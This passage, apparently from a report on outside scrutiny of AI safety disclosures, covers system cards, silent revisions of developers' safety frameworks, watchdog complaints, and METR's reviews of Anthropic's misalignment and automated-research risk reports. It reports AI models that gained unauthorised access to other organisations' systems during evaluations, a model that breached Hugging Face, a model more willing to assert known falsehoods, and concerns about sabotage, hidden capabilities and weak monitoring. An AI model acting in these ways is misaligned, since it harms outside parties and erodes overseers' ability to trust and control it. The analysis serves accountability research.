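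Someone with internal access could look at the measurements and see how Anthropic separated the contribution of AI from that of extra staff and computing power, whether the trend was rising when the card came out, and whether different measures disagreed. They might still argue about whether a factor of two is the right threshold, but they could find out whether the sentence described the data fairly, which the specialist could not learn by rereading the card.

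### Asking an AI model to read the card

An obvious reply to complaints about length and jargon is that readers can now get help from AI models. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Mowshowitz advises readers who find something confusing to "ask Fable, Opus or Sol".

Having an AI model read a system card costs very little. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At that price, an average system card costs about 33 cents to process and the entire Free Systems collection about $5, plus a small charge for the answers. The model can find every mention of prompt injection, explain what a success rate means, or list the sections that differ from the previous card. A lay reader with a good model can probably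 do much of what the specialist did with the Astra figures.

AI can also process many documents in the same way. Mamirov and colleagues built a pipeline that searches for public documentation on a model, then uses three language models to decide by majority vote whether each of 23 topics is covered in detail, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

Voting removes only the errors that most of the models don't share. If each of the three models wrongly judged 10 percent of topics, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. But language models learn from similar data and may be misled by the same confident paragraph. If they always made the same mistakes, the majority would still be wrong 10 percent of the time. Running the pipeline on many kinds of AI model, as the study describes, doesn't show whether its answers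 match those of human experts.

The pipeline also measures only whether the information is present, so the scores of about 80 percent for xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are very weak evidence of how good their tests were.

The most likely error for an individual reader is a summary that drops a qualifier. Without the words "sustained" and "AI-attributable", Anthropic's statement about acceleration becomes a broader and more comforting claim. Lay readers have the most reason to rely on a summary and are the least likely to notice the omission. Asking for page numbers and checking the important passages would catch many of these mistakes, and takes minutes instead of hours.

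Asking a developer's model to assess the developer's own card also creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic does a version of this in the Fable 5.1 card, which includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment. In the same card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than recent Claude models to assert things it knows to be false when instructed to, if it judges the harm to be low. That doesn't show that it misrepresents system cards, and a worried reader can use a competitor's model. But nobody seems to have published a test of how accurately any model summarises system cards.

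Even a perfect AI reader would have only the published text. It could point out that a card doesn't say how long the evaluators had to test the model, but it couldn't supply that information, make two different tests comparable, or give customers a reason to care about the results.

### Summaries, standard tables and machine-readable cards

Developers already write short summaries. OpenAI opens the Astra card with seven points, which it also published separately as the *Safety Overview*. Most are favourable, but one is the unwelcome finding that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A reader with five minutes would learn something important from the summary.

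The developer chooses what goes in the summary, so it can leave out important results. In its seven-point summary, OpenAI calls Astra significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor but gives no failure rate. Someone who read only the summary wouldn't learn that about two in every 1,000 attacks still succeeded in OpenAI's tests.

An outside summariser avoids the conflict of interest but still has to decide what matters. Free Systems has condensed the documentation for 28 models into summaries that resemble trading cards. Astra's card begins with a capability score of 99 and its reasoning and mathematics results, so a casual reader may learn more about the model's capabilities than its safety. Evaluation Cards, a website that presents evaluation results in a standard format, offers separate guides for researchers, policymakers, developers and the public. This seems sensible,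 since policymakers want to know what the evidence supports, while researchers want to know how to reproduce it.

Staufer and colleagues propose a checklist that developers could add to their existing system cards, covering who the evaluators were, what access they had, who paid them and who reviewed the work. This would add some length, and extra work for small evaluators, but it would make omissions easier to see. Current rules rarely require this information. Of the 21 laws, company policies and other governance frameworks they examined, only eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the evaluation process, and only two about access and resources.

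Mamirov and colleagues want developers to report 20 to 30 core fields in JSON, a format that software can read directly. That would largely solve the problem of one section having 97 different names, and would make it easy to monitor hundreds of models. But developers would still use different tests. Two of them could fill in a field called "cyber risk" with scores that can't be compared, and putting those scores in the same table might make them look comparable.

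Developers would have to run some of the same tests under the same conditions for readers to make real comparisons. Those tests will keep becoming too easy, so when developers replace one, they should run both the old and new versions on at least one model to let readers connect the two sets of results. OpenAI did something close to this in September 2026, when it updated some of its alignment evaluations. It kept Astra's original results in the main card and added its results on the new versions in an appendix.

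None of these proposals comes with evidence that readers understood more or made different decisions because of the new format. The nearest evidence comes from restaurant hygiene grades, which depend on an inspector's visit. A standard format for AI models could show readers that evidence is missing, but someone with access would still have to check any evidence a developer provides.

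## Tracking changes to safety frameworks

xAI used to have a numerical limit in its safety framework. It would deploy a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. In June 2026 the company replaced that limit with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk it identifies, and it published no account of the change. Someone who reads only the new text will find criteria that sound reasonable, and has no way to know that there was once a number.

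A weakened promise is hard to spot because it still reads like a promise. To notice the change, a reader needs the earlier version, the patience to compare two long documents, and some sense of which edits matter. *Lazy Prices* found that investors often miss such changes in annual reports. Developers could save readers this work by describing their own revisions accurately, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often they do.

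### How the study worked

Zhu gathered the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, 43 files in all. Nine of those were replacements that a developer had uploaded without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but in one replacement, still labelled version 1.1, Meta deleted a few words so that its framework no longer covered models that merely matched the best existing ones.

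Seven of the twelve developers had revised their frameworks at least once. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve of these revisions, comparing each version with the next. A commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, however weakly, so "we will" and "we may" both count. The resulting 710 entries include new commitments, and a commitment that lasted through several revisions has one entry for each.

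A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, how much the developer discloses, or what happens after a given result. Changing "will" to "may" is material, but rewording a commitment at the same strength is not. Zhu recorded whether each material change strengthened, weakened, removed, added or relocated a commitment. A relocated commitment survives only in another document or in a list of non-binding recommendations. Zhu counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another.

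The last step was to check whether the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, disclosed each material change to a commitment and the direction of that change.

| Code | What the reader learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | What changed and in which direction | Meta wrote that its response to "high" risk had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
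| Partially announced | Which area changed, but not how | Microsoft halved how often it must discuss improving its framework, and described this as "adjusting the update cadence" |
| Silent | Nothing about the change | OpenAI reduced a promise to enable outside research and government access to an optional clause, and left this out of its twelve-item changelog |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. It comes in two forms:

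strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

A partial announcement counts as a failure under the strict rate, because the reader still has to work out what happened, but the developer gets credit under the lenient rate for pointing to the right area.

### Anthropic's rewrite of its policy

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Zhu found 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 were additions. Anthropic had announced 28 of the 86, partially announced 31 and left 27 silent. So:

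strict rate = (27 + 31) ÷ 86 = 58 ÷ 86 = 0.67

lenient rate = 27 ÷ 86 = 0.31

The most controversial change was one that Anthropic announced. It had opened version 2.2 by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, it dropped that language and explained at length why it was moving away from such commitments.

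In one of the silent changes, Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document without linking the two in its account of the changes. The change to the timing of assessments was typical of those it announced only in part. Version 2.2 required a full assessment after, among other things, a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the scale of training. Anthropic announced that it would now publish risk reports every three to six months, but didn't mention that it had removed the old trigger.

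Even the strict rate is fairly generous. Anthropic removed a promise to delete model weights in some circumstances, and Zhu counted this as announced because the company had said it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". Few people would guess from that phrase that Anthropic had removed the promise.

Researchers at GovAI made their own comparison within weeks. They noticed that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations without explanation. But they also found reasons to be less alarmed, since existing protections remained in place and the old commitment to pause had always had an escape clause in case competitors didn't take similar precautions. Their first reaction was "rather negative" but became more positive as they studied the text. Careful readers can evidently do this work, though GovAI's researchers specialise in it.

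### Results across developers

The twelve revisions contained 392 material changes, and developers had published some account of eight of the revisions. Zhu found that 252 of these changes, or 64 percent, were silent under the strict definition and 118, or 30 percent, under the lenient one. The rates depend on how finely one divides the text, and grouping changes by section of the document lowers them to 49 and 20 percent.

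The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of any of them, so Zhu left them out of the rates. Leaving them out makes the industry look somewhat better. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the overall rates would be 71 and 43 percent.

Across all twelve revisions, 75 percent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes 173 commitments that developers added, and including them lowers the share to about 48 percent. Neither percentage shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because losing a promise to pause development could outweigh ten new promises to publish something.

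Under the strict definition, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. For version 3.1 of its framework, for example, Google DeepMind announced eight of its ten strengthenings and none of its six weakenings. Under the lenient definition, however, the overall rates are close, at 33 percent for weakenings and 30 percent for strengthenings. Developers mention the areas they have weakened about as often as those they have strengthened, but they are less likely to make the direction of the change clear when they weaken a commitment.

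SB 53 has required large developers to justify material modifications since January 2026. The strict rate was 60 percent in the three earlier revisions for which developers gave an account, and 67 percent in the five since. These groups are small and involve different companies, so we can't conclude that the law made accounts worse, but there is no sign that it made them more complete. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a developer can justify a revision without listing what is in it.

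### How far to trust the figures

One person designed the categories and made the final decisions. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and carried out all the reliability checks, so no second human coded anything independently. Anthropic's policy also accounts for 165 of the 392 changes used to calculate the main rates, so Anthropic's models helped judge how candid Anthropic had been.

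In a sample of 50 entries, two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material. They agreed much less about which ones the developer had announced, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was fully or partially announced.

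After Zhu re-examined 249 disputed entries, the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent, so the claim that developers leave most material changes unclear looks fairly solid. The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, so the claim that developers say nothing at all about three in ten material changes depends heavily on what counts as a mention.

Eight revisions are also too few to explain much about why some accounts are better than others. The gap between weakenings and strengthenings appears in seven of the eight, but OpenAI's revision contained only two strengthenings and Anthropic's version 3.0 only four. Without a comparison with other industries, it is unclear whether 64 percent is unusually high. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. Changelog writers may describe a revision theme by theme, or may be keener to talk about what they have added. Zhu has published the texts and the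 coding, so readers can check any entry.

### Why developers say they revise

Anthropic gave three main reasons for version 3.0: it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added another reason in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that the company's risk assessment seemed to be under "distortive pressures", because crossing the next thresholds would have triggered requirements he thought it couldn't meet without pausing. He wants people to judge revisions on their merits, without presuming that a change is bad.

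Outsiders can only judge the merits of changes they know about. In the third version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capability levels to identify the most critical threats. Zhu points out that one definition changed from AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" to progress accelerating "from historical rates". The company may have had a good reason to drop the number, but without it outsiders will find it harder to show that a model has reached that capability level.

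OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised a "sharper focus" on the most important risks and "stronger requirements" for minimising them. Zhu classified 30 of the revision's 32 changes to existing commitments as weakening, removing or relocating them, and the other two as strengthening them. Both descriptions could be fair if the two strengthened commitments mattered most, but that seems unlikely.

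OpenAI did list one of the weakenings in its changelog, a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that clause soon after publication. A listed change is easier to criticise, but a single case can't show that critics rely on changelogs. The framework's next revision will be another test. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said in August that it was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

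### Redlines and a duty to list changes

A redline is a marked-up copy of a document that shows every insertion and deletion since the previous version. On its policy page, Anthropic links to redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0. It promises in the current policy to record differences between versions in a changelog. The entry for 3.0 consists of a sentence calling the update a "comprehensive rewrite" and a link to the announcement.

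Zhu tested the value of a redline on the next revision, from 3.0 to 3.1. The revision contained five material changes, all visible in the redline. Someone who relied on Anthropic's two written summaries would have missed one and learned only the general area of another.

The same revision is a rare case of a developer crediting outside readers with a change to its document. Anthropic wrote that after the release of version 3.0, readers "noted two areas" where its language could be clearer. One was the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which people could interpret as doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress. This is good evidence that somebody read the policy closely and that the company acted on their comments, although it changed the wording of a commitment and apparently not its conduct.

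Anthropic described the updates as clarifications that did not significantly change the policy's substance, but Zhu classified four of the five material changes as weakenings. A redline shows readers the changed wording, but they still have to judge which description is right.

Redlines have other limits. Six of the 15 passages marked in that redline were purely editorial, and a redline of a complete rewrite would be mostly markings. Setting the versions side by side may work better for rewrites. One comparison presents two drafts of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, this way, although readers still have to match up sections that METR moved or renumbered.

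Small edits can also be important. In version 2.2, Anthropic amended a single footnote so that one of its security standards no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, partly because relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model. The redline shows the edit but not the number of such employees, which only Anthropic knows.

Zhu proposes a legal duty to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. SB 53 requires only a justification. The European Union's code of practice requires a changelog describing how and why a framework changed, but a developer could arguably satisfy this with a line as vague as Microsoft's. Stelling, Murray and colleagues had already argued in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*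 (2025) that changelogs with reasons would help outsiders distinguish changes that reflect learning from changes that weaken commitments. They had found that xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its commitments.

The duty would probably take developers little work, since they presumably know what they have changed. Anthropic came close to meeting it in July 2026 with the changelog for version 3.4, which listed five changes. One was that Anthropic must now share fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, where previously it had to share them with all regular-clearance staff. That entry is specific enough for readers to see the direction of the change.

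The main weakness is that developers would still decide which changes were material and whether they weakened anything. Anthropic might well have left some of the disputed changes in version 3.1 off such a list. Requiring a redline as well would make sense, because readers could then look for omissions. The EU's AI Office could do the checking in Europe, because signatories to the code must send it each update within five business days.

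### What AI Policy Watchtower catches

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, runs AI Policy Watchtower, a website that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced edits. The site also records apparent violations, which comparing two versions of a framework would not reveal. It doesn't calculate a silent revision rate.

xAI's honesty limit shows why this is useful. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes what The Midas Project found. A week after xAI published the limit in August 2025, it released a coding model that was dishonest 71.9 percent of the time on the same test. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A redline of the June 2026 revision would have shown the limit disappearing, but not that xAI had already released a model that exceeded it.

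Watchtower has also tracked commitments across documents. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and argues that Anthropic's more detailed promises are now the ones that aren't legally binding. If so, readers interested in enforcement need redlines of the compliance framework, but Anthropic's cover the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the compliance framework's changelog, Anthropic reports revising the risk tiers in all four categories in March 2026. But when Zhu looked for the three earlier versions, they were no longer on the site that hosts the current one, so readers could not check what had changed.

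The Midas Project campaigns for stronger rules, and companies dispute some of its findings. It is unclear how many people use Watchtower, but Google has answered questions from The Midas Project. When asked whether the company had published new risk evaluations for an upgraded Gemini model, a spokesperson said that evaluations of an earlier model applied, and later that Google had done additional tests.

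## Independent researchers and watchdog groups

The Midas Project is one of a small number of outside groups and individuals who read safety disclosures closely enough to dispute them. Most of these readers see only what developers publish. The research organisation METR sometimes also sees unpublished material, which makes it possible to check how much readers of the public text miss.

### Who does the reading

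Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards on his blog, also covers risk reports. His *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) works through Anthropic's 186-page August report, partly by section number. Several of his headings concern episodes that Anthropic describes more than 80 pages in. In one, the company ran unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. In another, it exposed a model's written reasoning to grading. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring the model.

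Even Mowshowitz has trouble keeping up. One developer published 715 pages in about four months, counting only the cards for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and the August risk report. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) told readers of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that his post on the company's stock-market filing would have to wait a day so that he could "actually Do the Reading", which he qualified with "Mostly".

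Zach Stein-Perlman, another individual researcher, has focused on whether the evidence in these documents supports the conclusions. He created AI Lab Watch, a website that scored developers on safety. In June 2025 he argued that the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly didn't support the companies' claims. He said the companies would report that a model did well on tests of biology or hacking, then conclude that it lacked dangerous abilities without explaining why such good results were reassuring. A reader can find this gap using only the published report, but finding it doesn't show whether the conclusion is wrong.

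Other readers look only for what concerns their own field. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, appeared the day after the document it discusses. The post points out that Anthropic had retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. It calls the revision "quiet", although Anthropic itself had disclosed the gap.

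METR is much slower. It published its review of the report's misalignment section 67 days after the report came out, and its review of the section on automated research after 83 days. These elapsed times may include long waits, so they don't measure how many hours the work took. The report assessed Anthropic's models as of July, and by the time METR published the first review in October, the company had already released Fable 5.1.

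### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Within days, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the framework and therefore SB 53, which had been in force for less than six weeks.

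*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the framework as requiring special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to guard against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

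OpenAI replied that it hadn't needed to. In the system card, it said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

| | When the safeguards are due | Whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed them |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | When a model reaches high cyber risk | Yes, since OpenAI had put it in that category |
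| OpenAI | When a model reaches high cyber risk and also has long-range autonomy | No, since OpenAI's tests did not show such autonomy |

OpenAI conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and said the sentence in the system card was meant to clarify what it had intended all along. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had also read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

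As a policy, OpenAI's version is fairly reasonable. A model that is good at hacking but loses track of its task after an hour is less likely to cause a disaster on its own than one that can work for a week. But SB 53 holds a developer to the framework it publishes, and OpenAI put the extra condition in a different document. Courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, but it is uncertain whether they would treat a safety framework the same way. If courts instead accepted the developer's reading, developers would have a good reason to write vaguely.

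The Midas Project also disputed whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. Even on OpenAI's reading, the company has to know this, and it admits that it has no definitive test. It relied instead on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That makes the new model's lack of long-range autonomy harder to take on trust, but it doesn't disprove it, since benchmark tasks may be far shorter than the operations OpenAI had in mind.

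Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of a company that writes its own plan. OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by adding a sentence to its framework and publishing a justification.

The complaint shows that outsiders can find a possible breach by comparing two public documents. In response, OpenAI publicly defended its interpretation and said it was confident that it had complied with the law. When Nolan asked California's attorney general about the case in February, a representative said the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. It is unclear whether the office has investigated since. OpenAI has promised to rewrite the framework, and could then put the autonomy condition where The Midas Project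 said it should have been.

### Errors that reviewers brought to light

In the clearest case of outside review improving a disclosure, the improvement came before the reviewer had read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. Anthropic found the incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts.

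*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that its search had missed some. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It found no further cases of similar or worse severity. Anthropic might have discovered the gap eventually, but by its own account it did so because it was preparing for METR's review.

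METR also found a mistake in an earlier risk report, from February 2026. Anthropic had argued in that report that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, citing a survey of how its own staff used the model. In its May 2026 review, METR pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also criticized the survey's small sample, which makes a single miscounted answer matter more. In a survey of 20 people, for example, the same mistake could turn 19 noes and one missing answer into 20 noes.

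METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it wrote a second review that allowed for the anticipated changes. That version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic could easily correct the count, but it would be harder to fix the survey's framing and coarse questions, or to answer METR's objection that AI might speed up research to a dangerous degree well before automating it completely.

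A similar exchange had taken place over Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, meaning the risk that the model secretly undermines people's work. In its March 2026 review, METR published its comments on two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and said it expected the public text to come to resemble the later one. Publishing both sets of comments lets readers see which complaints Anthropic dealt with.

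There is less evidence of how readers use these disclosures when they have only the public text. Google published its first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro almost a month after the model became available, and the report did not mention outside testing. An update referred to "third-party external testers" without naming them. Critics later argued that Google had broken commitments it made at an international summit in Seoul. They could establish the dates and the omission from public documents, but Google revealed only when questioned that the UK AI Security Institute had not received the model until after its release.

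It is even harder to tell who, if anyone, prompted OpenAI's revisions to the GPT-6 Astra card. Six days after publication, OpenAI explained which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model, and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A careful critic would raise points like these, but the change log doesn't show whether one did.

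Critics sometimes get a reply from a company's chief executive. In October, Calvin posted a list of complaints about Anthropic, and Dario Amodei replied at length. Amodei wrote that the public benefits from having "people whose job is to scrutinize the actions of frontier AI companies". By Mowshowitz's account, he accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of the matters better. One was a letter to Congress in which the company blamed the incidents with Claude on misconfiguration, a claim it later walked back. He defended the looser safety policy and the separate compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. Calvin got an admission about how the company communicates, but no change to either document.

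Most of the corrections with a documented cause involve METR. This pattern may exaggerate METR's importance, because METR publishes its exchanges with developers, while an employee who reads a blog post and fixes a card may do so without recording why.

### METR's review of the misalignment section

In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. The argument consists of eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern whether training could have produced severe, hidden misalignment that testing missed, and whether Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would limit the harm if it had.

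METR published its review of this argument on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight". They relied only on the internal version of the report, which included material that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed no conclusions in response to its comments.

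Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Based on some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of only the public version could have reached the same verdict of "low" while trusting the monitoring too much.

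That mistake matters more as models improve. To take made-up numbers, suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 5 percent chance that a capable model would try, and a 10 percent chance that monitoring would miss the attempt. Then:

risk = 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 1 in 20,000

If monitoring would miss 40 percent of attempts, the risk is four times higher, at 1 in 5,000, which a reviewer might still call low. Once a model certainly has the capability, the risk is 1 in 200 under the original assumption about monitoring and 1 in 50 under the 40 percent assumption. The October conclusion depended mostly on the probability that the model has the capability, which rises with each new generation of models.

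Capability is also the easiest of the three for outsiders to check, because they can test a released model themselves. In a June 2026 progress report, METR lists evidence of this kind, including a benchmark on which AI agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which is to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR also counts "noteworthy absences of evidence", because somebody would probably have noticed if a model could do something dramatic. Outsiders can't use these methods to check models that a developer keeps to itself, or how well the developer monitors them.

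### How far the public text can support a judgement

In its public report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup of just below two. Although the company thought this more likely too high than too low, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

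The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it gave readers little indication that Anthropic was within about 1.5 percent of two on one of its own measures. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

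A public report can also present too little evidence for a conclusion that is probably right. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original February report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. This later evidence helped as much as privileged access did.

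In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the private risk report and extensive other internal data, but it reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

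Anthropic has a good reason for the redactions, since a public account of how to speed up AI research would be useful to rivals and could make the risk worse. But when evidence is redacted, deeper access can produce findings that are better founded and also harder for anyone else to check. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to weigh it. Outsiders mostly have to trust that METR chose the right interpretation.

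Public text alone can show that a developer contradicted itself, skipped a step in an argument or left something out. It is poor evidence of whether the examples in a report are representative or whether a safeguard works as well as the developer implies.

### How independent the reviewers are

The blogger SE Gyges is the most forceful critic of METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. The essay responds to Amodei's proposal that every frontier developer give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator and compared the arrangement to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they regulate.

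Some of the criticism concerns METR's funding. METR refuses cash from AI companies for its work but accepts free use of their models for research. Gyges values this access in the millions of dollars. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Under an earlier name, the foundation also funded the organisation from which METR spun out.

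Personal ties also connect these organizations. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Several prominent METR employees formerly held senior roles at the foundation. People also move between reviewers and developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote the October review, previously worked at OpenAI. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if the rules for accountants applied.

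METR has mostly responded to such worries with disclosure. It states that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In its reviews, it explains what it saw, whether the developer could redact the text, and whether the developer did. This is more than most evaluators disclose, since few of the evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined mentioned conflicts of interest. But disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it, and outside readers can't judge how much a friendship affected what METR wrote.

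A more direct test is what METR has said about Anthropic's reports.

| Anthropic's claim | Did METR agree? | METR's main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025: sabotage risk is very low | Yes | Disagreed with parts of the argument |
| February 2026: risk from automated research is very low | Yes | The report's evidence was inadequate |
| August 2026: misalignment risk is low | Yes, as a best guess | The methods might miss a higher risk |
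| August 2026: risk from automated research is low | Yes | The models may have crossed the early warning threshold |

The first row comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR has endorsed the conclusion every time, which is what one would expect from a captured reviewer, but also from an honest one if the risk really was low. METR's reservations count in its favour, because Anthropic would surely have preferred to do without them. But they don't show what METR would do if it thought a profitable model was dangerous and it could lose its access by saying so, a choice it hasn't had to make in these reviews.

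Anthropic has since given up some of its control. According to a Japanese news site (Kanehiro Akinai, 2026), the company announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and desks, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. It could have vetoed the October review, whose writers it had engaged before the announcement.

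Some of Gyges's objections still apply after this change. Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, while a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Anthropic also chose the reviewer. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could at least have taken that choice away from management by requesting a review itself, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report. Illinois will require independent audits starting in 2028.

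The other problem is a shortage of staff. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and only some of them evaluate models. Its team of six at Anthropic is already about 17 percent of its staff. Teams of that size at all four companies in its pilot would require 24 people, more than two-thirds of its staff. Other organisations could take on some of the work, but they would probably recruit from the same small group of people who understand frontier models well enough to review them, many of whom have worked at a developer or know someone who does.

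## Projects that rate developers on safety

Several organisations turn developers' safety disclosures into a score or letter grade. They rely mostly on what companies choose to publish rather than on inspections. There is decent evidence that ratings have led some companies to disclose more, but much weaker evidence that they have made companies behave more safely.

### How documents become a grade

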